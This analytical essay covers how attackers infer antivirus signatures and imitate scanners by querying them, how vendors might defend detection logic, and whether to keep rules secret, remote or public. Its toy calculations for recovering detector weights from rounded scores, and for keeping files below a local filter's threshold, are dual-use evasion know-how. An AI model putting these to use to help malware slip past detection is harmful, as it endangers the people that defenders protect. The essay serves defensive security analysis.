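An attacker learns little from discovering that a signature is a hash, since it describes only a file the attacker already has. A byte pattern can reveal what the vendor's analysts noticed. One pattern in the study contained the Windows product key of Anubis, a system researchers used to run suspicious programs safely. The malware looked for that key to tell whether someone was studying it, and the scanner treated this check as a sign that a program was malicious.

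When the researchers copied the recovered patterns into harmless programs, 68% caused a false alarm, which confirms that those patterns were enough by themselves to trigger detection. The rate ranged from 23% for one commercial scanner to 95% for ClamAV, so some vendors evidently check what surrounds a match more carefully than others.

This kind of inference recovers only what the available samples can show. One ClamAV signature for the Virut family accepts any of five values at a particular position, but the researchers recovered only three because their collection contained only those variants. If a file matches two signatures, neither can be inferred from it, because when one is disabled the other still triggers detection. Overlapping rules therefore make individual rules harder to infer. They also protected one Cortex detection when InfoGuard Labs tried to bypass it. The method could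 not handle code that the scanner unpacks before checking it, and the researchers did not cover heuristics or behavioural detection.

The products' signatures had little in common. Only 5.2% of the inferred signatures overlapped completely with another vendor's, and 21.9% did not resemble any other vendor's. Inferring one product's rules therefore reveals little about the details of its competitors' rules.

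Yang and colleagues provide newer support for this approach by comparing the places they had found in malicious files with ClamAV's published signatures. They could locate the real signature in 96.64% of the files, and their result overlapped with it in 97.39% of those. The trained copies then predicted such places in new files. They found 85% of the places that mattered on average, but only 64% of the regions they pointed to contained one. For Defender, only 36% did, so an analyst would have to check every prediction against the scanner.

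Filippi also extracted byte patterns from her copies, and reports that they were on average 82% to 89% similar to the closest signature in ClamAV's database. This figure is hard to interpret without a comparison with random sequences, because the measure takes the best partial match in a very large collection, where a short random sequence might also score well. She tested the patterns on her copies and not on the real products because she found the products' results on modified files unreliable, although the other two teams relied on such results. The difference may come from how she modified the files, since some of her tests blanked out everything except the pattern, which leaves hardly anything that a scanner would recognise as a program.

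### Defences against an attacker with a private copy

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) sorts the defences into detecting attacks, preventing them, proving ownership afterwards, and combinations of these. Many of these defences suit a model on the owner's server better than a product the attacker can reset or run in many copies at once.

Returning only verdicts is the simplest precaution, and many scanners already do it. Attackers who saw only verdicts still reached the agreement rates of 93% to 97%. Withholding the score prevents exact recovery of a model's scale and slows copying, but Yang and colleagues' setup handled about 35 queries a second, so it could make a hundred times the 1,485 queries of the Amazon example in a little over an hour. The product must also keep attackers from reading the score in memory.

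Rounding a detector's scores gives only limited protection. If the toy detector rounds its probabilities to one decimal, the three inputs return 0.0, 0.3 and 0.1, and the simple calculation fails because a probability of zero has no finite log-odds. But with *b* at 0, the reported score changes from 0.4 to 0.5 when *a* reaches about 1.4, and from 0.5 to 0.6 when *a* reaches about 1.6. The true probabilities at those two points must be 0.45 and 0.55, whose log-odds are −0.2 and 0.2. The log-odds rise by 0.4 while *a* rises by 0.2, so the weight of *a* is 2. The attacker needs perhaps 20 queries instead of the two needed with exact scores, but still gets the true weight, which can't be recovered from bare verdicts.

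Rate limits interfere with normal use of the product. A full scan of a well-filled disk can cover several hundred thousand files, more than the 200,891 in Yang and colleagues' training set. If a vendor allowed only 10,000 scans a day, an honest customer who reached the limit could not scan any more files that day. An attacker querying as many files as that training set contains would need about 20 days with one machine, or one day with 20 virtual machines. The counter is also stored on the attacker's disk, so restoring the machine to an earlier state resets it.

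A server can detect suspicious queries by comparing them across accounts and over time. A product on an endpoint has only its own history, which it loses when the attacker restores the machine. It could look for long runs of nearly identical files, but software developers produce those whenever they rebuild a program. Vendors have a better chance when the installed product stays online, as it did in the test laboratories that Sophos and Unit 42 found. The imitation studies, however, needed only an ordinary subscription, trial or free scanner, and did not need to run any malware.

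Yang and colleagues suggest, without testing the idea, that a product could give misleading or random answers when it detects probing. If a product flipped each verdict with 10% probability, an attacker could scan each file nine times and take the majority, which would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. Customers would scan each file once, so one in ten of the malicious files the product recognised would get through. Limiting random answers to suspected probing would spare most customers, but the product would have to recognise the probing.

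They also suggest keeping several independent sets of patterns and choosing among them at random. This is more useful if the choice differs between installations, because what an attacker learns from one copy then doesn't fully apply to a victim's machine. But an attacker who can reinstall the product can collect the sets. With three sets assigned at random, ten fresh installations would include all three about 95% of the time. The vendor would also have to write and test three sets, each good enough to protect customers by itself.

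*Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists combining several models as a way to obscure a model's behaviour, but commercial scanners already combine several methods, and the imitators copied their verdicts anyway. The guide also describes watermarks and fingerprints, which help an owner prove that somebody copied a model. For example, a vendor could make its detector react oddly to a few harmless files that nobody else has, then check whether a rival's product reacts the same way. That might help in court against a company, but it doesn't prevent copying, and a criminal group has no product for the vendor to examine.

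Faster updates also give limited protection when verdicts seldom change. After seven months of updates, copies of seven products still agreed with the updated products on almost 96% of the old files. All these defences work better when the vendor makes the decision on its own server, where the attacker cannot reset anything.

### What querying doesn't reveal

A copy can only reproduce behavior that its training queries triggered. If one malicious file in a million meets the condition of an exemption, the 100,478 malicious files in Yang and colleagues' training set would have only about a 10% chance of including one. Even if they did, training would probably smooth over that single odd result. A copy that missed the exemption could still score 100% on a test set of ordinary files.

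Tramèr and colleagues measure how often a copy disagrees with the original, both on realistic test inputs and over the whole range of possible inputs. Studies of antivirus imitation report the first measure. A copy can do well on it and still differ greatly from the original on inputs unlike any ordinary file, which is often where a vendor's exemptions apply. These studies were even less likely to reproduce the shared exemption in Cortex, because it affected behavioural rules, which none of them tried to copy.

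The exact threshold can also stay hidden. If the toy detector returns only verdicts, a constant of −3 with a threshold of 0.5 causes the same alarms as a constant of −2 with a threshold of 0.731. An attacker who also sees scores can narrow the threshold to the gap between the highest score without an alarm and the lowest score with one. That estimate applies only to the installation queried. Yang and colleagues tested the products with their default settings, and a company that has made its product stricter or added exemptions may get different verdicts.

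Rules for threats the attacker has no example of are the hardest to copy by querying, because inferring a signature requires a file or an action that triggers it. A filter for an undisclosed flaw, such as one of TippingPoint's, will not respond to any collection of known malware, so an outsider would have to read the filter to copy it.

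## Keeping detection logic secret, remote or public

A rule for an undisclosed flaw is hard to copy by querying, but if it ships with the product, anyone who has the product can try to extract it. The vendor can prevent this by keeping the rule on its own servers and sending endpoints only the verdicts. It can also publish the rule, or ship it encrypted and accept that some people will read it. The vendor can choose separately for each kind of content, because a list of file hashes has little in common with a rule for an unpatched flaw.

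### Letting the vendor's server decide

In a remote design, the endpoint sends information about a file or event to the vendor, whose server applies the detection logic and returns a verdict. With the toy detector, the endpoint would measure *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, send both numbers and get back the verdict "malicious". The weights, the threshold and the exemption for the business partner never reach the customer's machine, so nobody can read them there.

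How much this hides depends on what the endpoint sends. The table assumes a machine that handles 10,000 files a day, averaging 2 MB each.

| What the endpoint sends | Data per day | What the vendor can hide | What the vendor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 32-byte hash | 320 KB | The list of known files | Which known files the customer has |
| 1,000 features of four bytes each | 40 MB | The model, threshold and exemptions | Measured properties of every file |
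| The whole file | 20 GB | All of these and the feature extractor | Everything in the file |

Hashes take little bandwidth to send, but the server can match them only against files that have already been classified. Sending features instead lets the server classify new files too, but the product must then contain the feature extractor, which shows an attacker which properties the detector uses.

If a remote service takes a tenth of a second to answer each query, checking 10,000 files a day adds about 17 minutes of waiting. The product can cache earlier verdicts, which cuts the wait to ten seconds if only one file in a hundred is new. The cache has to identify files by their contents. Elze warns that clean verdicts stored by file location stay in force after the contents change.

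When detection runs on the vendor's server, an attacker can still send queries and learn from the answers, but the vendor can count and limit them. Testing the malicious files that Yang and colleagues used to imitate one antivirus product took about 6.7 million queries, or 53 hours on a local scanner. With a limit of 10,000 queries per customer per day, it would take 670 days. An attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, but would have to obtain each one, and the vendor can close them.

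Making detection decisions on a remote server doesn't protect the endpoint itself. An intruder who controls a victim's machine can make the product send the features of a harmless file, ignore the server's answer or cut the connection.

### What remote decisions cost the customer

The best evidence on what endpoint products send to their vendors comes from the Tyrol Chamber of Commerce's *Transparency Review and Accountability in Cyber Security* (2025), a study of 14 business products. The Austrian chamber commissioned it from the MCI university in Innsbruck, and the testing laboratory AV-Comparatives helped with the technical part. The testers installed each product on a machine, recorded its network traffic while they browsed and opened clean and malicious files, and then left the machine idle for 24 hours.

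All 14 products sent the computer's name and the user's Windows name. When they found malware, all of them sent the file's name and full path, and those from Bitdefender, Check Point and WithSecure also uploaded the file. Six products sent the names, paths and hashes of clean programs. Trellix's product sent only the hash, so a lookup can work without the name and path. Check Point's product uploaded a harmless spreadsheet that the testers had downloaded.

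These findings are a minimum. The testers could not decrypt some products' traffic, so a product that appeared to send little may have sent more. The study does not rank the vendors.

Administrators can usually restrict what leaves the machine, though this reduces protection. ESET's product, for example, lets them choose which types of file it may submit. A company that excludes documents keeps its contracts private, but the vendor then can't analyse documents with malicious macros. Most EDR products offered only an on/off setting for their continuous recording. The study also surveyed 60 people, mostly from Austrian businesses, who rated control over data sharing at 4.11 out of 5. Only protection against threats scored higher, at 4.23.

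All 14 vendors say their products still protect a machine that has lost its connection, so each product must keep some working detection logic on the endpoint. Many vendors also offer a reputation service that runs on the customer's own server. This protects privacy by keeping queries inside the company, but it puts the service's data back on hardware the customer controls, where extraction is again a risk.

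A customer who sends data to a vendor also has to trust the country the vendor works in. In March 2022 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security warned against using Kaspersky's antivirus products because of possible influence by the Russian state. It did not allege a technical flaw. Kaspersky called the decision political and pointed to its data processing in Switzerland. The Tyrol Chamber of Commerce study found no difference between Kaspersky's practices and those of the other vendors.

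### A local filter in front of a hidden rule

A split design sends only doubtful cases to the server. Chrome's phishing protection, for example, uses small local models to select pages for Google's servers to check.

Suppose the toy detector's endpoint contains only one rule, which sends any file with *a* of at least 1 to a server that holds the full model. The server receives a file with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 and flags it, and receives a file with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 and clears it. It would also flag a file with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 2.5, which has log-odds of 1 + 2.5 − 3 = 0.5 and a probability of 0.62, but the endpoint never sends that file.

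The system therefore can't catch malware that the local filter doesn't forward. If the filter forwards 98% of malware and the server recognises 95% of what arrives, the system catches about 93%. An attacker who has read the local rule can keep a file below its threshold, so that the file never reaches the hidden model, however good that model is. Elze lists quick preliminary filters, cached verdicts and lost contact with the cloud service among the reasons why a lack of alerts doesn't prove that nothing happened.

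A broader filter is harder to evade, but it sends more files to the server. The vendor can also have endpoints forward a random sample of the files that passed. With a 1% sample, a malicious file on a single machine has a 99% chance of never reaching the server. If the same file is on 500 machines, the chance that none of them forwards it is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Sampling works well against mass campaigns but poorly against an attack on a single company. Most of the files it uploads are harmless.

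Split designs work less well for detecting malicious behaviour. *Perks of Sigma and YARA rules in an EDR*, by the French EDR vendor HarfangLab, explains that a central log system evaluates events afterwards, whereas an agent on the endpoint can block an action as it happens. HarfangLab keeps its rules in the agent for that reason, and so that the agent works without a network.

### Vendors that show their rules

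InfoGuard Labs, which decrypted the Cortex rules, named Elastic and HarfangLab as exceptions among vendors that mostly keep their detection logic closed. In 2020 Elastic published the rules for its SIEM, a system that collects and searches logs from across a company. Before it published its endpoint rules, a researcher unpacked and decoded some of them from an installed copy. Elastic replied on its forum that it had compressed the files and scrambled them with a simple symmetric key, but never meant them to be secret because a dedicated person would get at them anyway.

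Elastic then opened a second public collection, announced in *Continued leadership in open and transparent security*. It holds the behavioural rules and YARA signatures that Elastic's endpoint product uses on Windows, macOS and Linux. Elastic describes the collection as the entire set and promises to update it along with the product. In an undated count, Elastic lists more than 1,100 prebuilt rules, over 760 of them for the SIEM and the rest for endpoints.

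That announcement covers rules and signatures, but not the weights of Elastic's malware models. Elastic said on its forum that outsiders could test the models through VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many scanners. Outsiders can therefore query the models without being able to read their weights.

HarfangLab customers can read and change the product's more than 2,000 rules in its console. The company's chief strategy officer told Techzine that all of the rules are open and customisable. Fewer people can see rules in a console than in a public collection, but a criminal with a stolen customer login could also read them.

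According to the Tyrol study, Cisco and Kaspersky run transparency centres where enterprise customers can examine source code and detection rules, and Microsoft's centres admit government agencies. All 14 products in the study are closed source, and their licences forbid reverse engineering. Only half of the vendors promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith, so anyone who finds a bad rule in another vendor's product risks legal action by reporting how they found it.

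### The case for openness

Elastic's main argument is that customers can't tell whether a vendor reduces their risk unless the vendor shows them how. A customer who can read the rules can find gaps, such as the shared exemption in Cortex, and cover them with other controls.

A single customer who finds an error in a shared rule can help every other customer, because they all benefit from the correction. Few customers are likely to read 2,000 rules, however, and in the Austrian survey vendor transparency came eleventh out of 12 priorities, with a score of 3.82.

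Openness also lets outsiders find errors. From January to September 2025, Elastic offered rewards for running a program on a protected Windows machine without triggering Elastic's behavioural rules. Evading one rule but triggering another did not count as a full bypass, so Elastic was testing the layers' combined protection, which is what matters to customers.

Elastic's bounty didn't cover bypasses that relied only on the rules' public exceptions. That is understandable, because anyone can find those by reading the rules, but it meant that outsiders got no reward for reporting the kind of weakness that did the most damage in Cortex.

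Outside scrutiny also creates work for the vendor. Elastic Security Labs reports that Elastic's bounty programme received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, because language models had made reports easier to write. Elastic built an automated system to sort them for roughly $2 each. On 764 reports with known outcomes, the system's decisions matched those of human engineers 85% of the time. Sorting the half-year's reports this way costs under $3,000, but engineers still have to deal with the valid reports and the system's mistakes. The report count covers every Elastic product, so it doesn't show how much work the published rules cause.

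A vendor that publishes its rules needs them to catch attackers who have read them. Elastic says it targets techniques that attackers can hardly avoid and puts further layers behind each rule. Elastic (2025) explains that attackers reuse core techniques across vulnerabilities, so a rule for a technique stays useful longer than a rule for one vulnerability. A vendor that keeps its rules secret could write them the same way, but has less reason to.

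### The case for secrecy

The main worry about publication is that it helps less skilled attackers. A capable team may be able to decrypt a product's rules, but most criminals can't, and a public collection gives them the rules without that work. Elastic answers that attackers will get the logic anyway, from the disk, from memory or by trial and error. Emeric Boit, HarfangLab's lead threat analyst, argues that ordinary cybercriminals make little effort to hide and usually just switch off the security product, while advanced attackers prepare so carefully that visible rules make little difference to them.

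The evidence fits the second half of Boit's answer better than the first. Ordinary criminals paid AVCheck to test their malware, and the operator of the laboratory that Sophos discovered went on to deploy ransomware. Such people do care whether a product detects them, and published rules would save them some tests. Elastic's answer is sound for determined attackers, but "anyway" leaves out the effort that extraction takes. Publication matters most to attackers who would read a rule but not spend days extracting it. If language models keep making extraction easier, that group will shrink and publishing rules will do less harm.

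Both companies also market their openness as an advantage over competitors, and neither supports its position with measurements of how often attackers evade open and closed products.

Secrecy can also stop a group from learning about a new rule and changing its malware before the vendor has found all the victims. Vendors therefore delay publication. Elastic's 2025 report describes a case from September 2024 in which a researcher noticed suspicious activity on a customer's Linux server. Elastic's analysts took the malware apart, wrote signatures and improved their behavioural rules, and the company published a full report on the campaign after the investigation.

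Vendors don't have the right to publish some content, such as a flaw that a researcher reported in confidence or attack information that a partner shared on condition that it stay private. Neither Elastic nor HarfangLab answers this objection, and the only answer may be to keep such material out of the published set.

Elastic expects some competitors to copy its rules without giving anything back. It accepts this in exchange for better security for everyone, and argues that customers also pay for the system that runs the rules. That argument is weaker for a small company whose rules are most of what it sells.

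### Where secrecy on the endpoint still pays

Signing is worth its cost under every policy, because an intruder can alter a public rule file as easily as an encrypted one.

Encryption suits content that loses its value within days, provided nobody has studied the scheme yet. A vendor could therefore keep a new scheme in reserve and first ship it with an urgent rule. The vendor would have to test the code beforehand, and each reserve scheme has this advantage only once.

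Keys that change by release help little, as the Cortex update showed, and keys that differ by customer only suit content that also differs.

The vendor can also send different content to different customers. Suppose a product has 400 general exemptions, each for a particular business program, and a typical company uses 12 of them. If the vendor sends each company only the exemptions it needs, someone who extracts one copy learns 3% of the list. An attacker with a trial account could claim to use other programs, but would have to name each one.

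A well-written exemption doesn't need to be secret. If the toy detector exempts any file that names the business partner as its origin, anyone who reads the exemption can put that name on a file to get it exempted. If it exempts only files with the partner's valid digital signature, the reader would also need the partner's private key to do this. Elastic said on its forum that its agent checks that a certificate is valid and comes from a trusted authority, as well as comparing names. Such checks can fail if somebody steals a key or misuses a genuine signed program, so the exemption should also cover as few actions as possible.

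### Ownership marks

Owners who want to use a watermark to prove copying normally add it while they train the model. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds one to a model already inside a finished phone app. The method is meant for app stores to use, because many app developers don't know how to protect a model.

The tool extracts the model from the app and rebuilds it in an editable form. It then alters some weights so that the model gives a chosen wrong answer whenever an image contains a secret pattern, and puts the model back in the app. In an app that checks construction workers' safety gear, for example, the altered model labeled an image containing the pattern as "gloves" when it showed a worker without a helmet. To test a suspect app, the owner submits images with the pattern and counts the chosen wrong answers.

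Huang and colleagues set the limit at 40% after comparing 100 marked and 100 unmarked models. Suppose an innocent model gives the chosen answer for 10% of marked images, and a stolen one does so for 80%. In a test of 20 images, where the limit is eight, the innocent model would reach it about once in 2,400 tests, and the stolen one would fall short about once in 66,000. A small test can therefore separate the two quite reliably, as long as the real rates are that far apart.

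The tool marked 327 of 403 apps from Google Play (81%). The rest failed because the app resisted repackaging or its encrypted model couldn't be extracted. The tool extracted 19 of the 21 encrypted models in the sample, while the method of Sun and colleagues extracted only seven. Adding the mark requires the same access a thief would need, so the tool's success is further evidence that encryption on a phone can fail.

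Marking reduced the models' accuracy by less than one percentage point when plenty of suitable images were available. When no information about the models' categories was available, accuracy fell by between 3.5 and 12.8 points, which would be far too much for a malware detector.

The mark remained detectable in tests against three methods of copying a model through its outputs. Because Huang and colleagues considered such models read-only, they did not test attackers who retrain or trim the stolen model. Their own tool removes that restriction, so a skilled thief might be able to remove it too.

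Nearly all the tested models classify images, although two classify text. The method changes a neural network's weights, so it would need redesigning for decision trees or handwritten rules. If a secret pattern made a detector call malware harmless, anyone who discovered it could use it to evade detection, so a security vendor's mark should only make the detector flag harmless files. Even a perfect mark does not prevent evasion, because an attacker can study a marked model without showing it to anyone.

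### What buyers can do

Elze calls protection that depends on hidden logic "temporary friction." Buyers seldom get to choose how their vendor protects its rules, so he advises them to assume that attackers have read the rules and to invest in controls that work regardless.

He first recommends hardening the machines. Application control lets a computer run only approved programs, so it can block a malicious program that no detection rule covers. Companies should enforce the policy, since only logging violations does not block any programs. They should also limit administrator rights, so that an attacker who gets past the endpoint product gains less.

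Elze also suggests that companies collect the raw events from their endpoints and write their own detections. The vendor's product may send an event to the console without raising an alarm, and the company's own rule can catch it. An attacker with a copy of the product can't read these rules, because they exist only in that company's systems. He recommends exercises that assume the endpoint product misses the first break-in, to test whether anything else raises an alarm.

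He also emphasizes monitoring logins, because intruders usually need somebody's account to move through a network. Useful signs include a login token appearing on a device other than the one that received it, or an unexpected change to an administrator group. These checks use the login system's records, so an intruder can't avoid them by evading the endpoint product.

He also recommends decoy files and accounts. Nobody has a legitimate reason to touch them, so any use is suspicious. They depend on secrecy, but each company can choose its own, and reading the product doesn't reveal them. Decoys that a vendor installs the same way everywhere are easier to recognise. Elastic, whose product places decoy files to detect ransomware, acknowledged on its forum that it had prioritised easy cleanup over hiding them completely.

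A company can check how much it depends on one product by tracing its serious alerts back to their sources. If most come from the endpoint product, Elze says, the other layers are decorative. He argues from experience and gives no figures for how many intrusions these measures would stop. Most of the measures are established practice, so a buyer loses little by adopting them even if the vendor's rules are better hidden than Elze thinks.

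### Sorting five kinds of content

A vendor deciding whether to keep a piece of detection content secret, host it remotely or publish it can ask what a reader would learn from it that a few test scans wouldn't show, how quickly the product needs a detection result, and how long the content stays valuable. The answers lead to different policies for five common items.

| Content | Where the product decides | Who may read it |
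|---|---|---|
| List of malicious file hashes | On the endpoint for current malware, on the server for the rest | Anyone |
| Behavioural rule | On the endpoint | Anyone, once any related investigation is over |
| Exemption list | On the endpoint | The customers it applies to |
| Decision-tree model | On the endpoint, with doubtful files sent to the server | Only the vendor, though it should expect extraction |
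| Rule for an unpatched vulnerability | On the server, or on the machines of verified customers | Only the vendor and those customers until the patch is out |

The hash list is split between the endpoint and a server because of its size. A billion hashes take up 32 GB, too much for every laptop, so the endpoint keeps only the ones it is likely to need. Publishing the list does the vendor little harm, because a reader can only look up files they already have. Server lookups also help the vendor, because a criminal who checks unreleased malware gives the vendor a hash to watch for, which an offline lookup would not.

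A behavioural rule has to run on the endpoint because it must stop an action within moments. Publishing it brings outside testing and pushes its authors to detect techniques that attackers can't easily abandon. The vendor should hold back a rule if publishing it would alert a particular group that it has been discovered, but only until the investigation ends.

Secrecy misleads vendors most about exemptions, because an exemption that seems safe while hidden may become unsafe once somebody sees it. Before hiding an exemption, the vendor should narrow it until it would be safe to publish, for example by requiring a valid signature. Customers should be able to see every exemption that applies to them. Exemptions that a customer wrote for itself describe its own software, so the vendor should encrypt them with a key that only that customer's machines hold.

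For the tree model, ordinary encryption takes little effort and stops a rival from simply copying the file. Stronger hiding would add little protection against evasion, because imitators can reproduce most of a detector's verdicts without reading its weights. A second model on the server that uses different features would be a better use of the effort. The toy detector could clear files that score below 0.2, block those above 0.5 and send the rest to the server. The server model would then check the file with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which scores 0.27 and would otherwise pass.

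A rule for an unpatched vulnerability is the hardest case, because it can protect the vendor's customers while endangering everybody else. Suppose a million machines have the flaw and 10,000 of them belong to customers. Without a rule, attackers have a 2% chance of finding the flaw before the patch. Shipping the rule raises that chance to 10%, because somebody may extract it, but the rule stops nine in ten attacks on customers' machines. The table uses these invented figures to show the expected number of machines open to attack.

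| | Without the rule | With the rule on customers' machines |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 200 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 19,800 | 99,000 |

Shipping the rule halves the customers' risk but raises everyone else's fivefold. A vendor would therefore ship it if it considered only its customers, but not if it counted all the machines.

A better choice is often a rule that describes what attackers do after using the flaw. In September 2024 a researcher disclosed serious vulnerabilities in CUPS, the printing system on many Linux computers. A rule in Elastic's 2025 report looks for a command shell started by a particular part of CUPS, and it caught all 33 of Elastic's own test attacks. Such a rule reveals which component is involved, but not how to exploit it. A vendor with advance knowledge of a flaw could ship an even more general rule that covers many programs, keep the precise rule on its server,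 and publish it with the patch.
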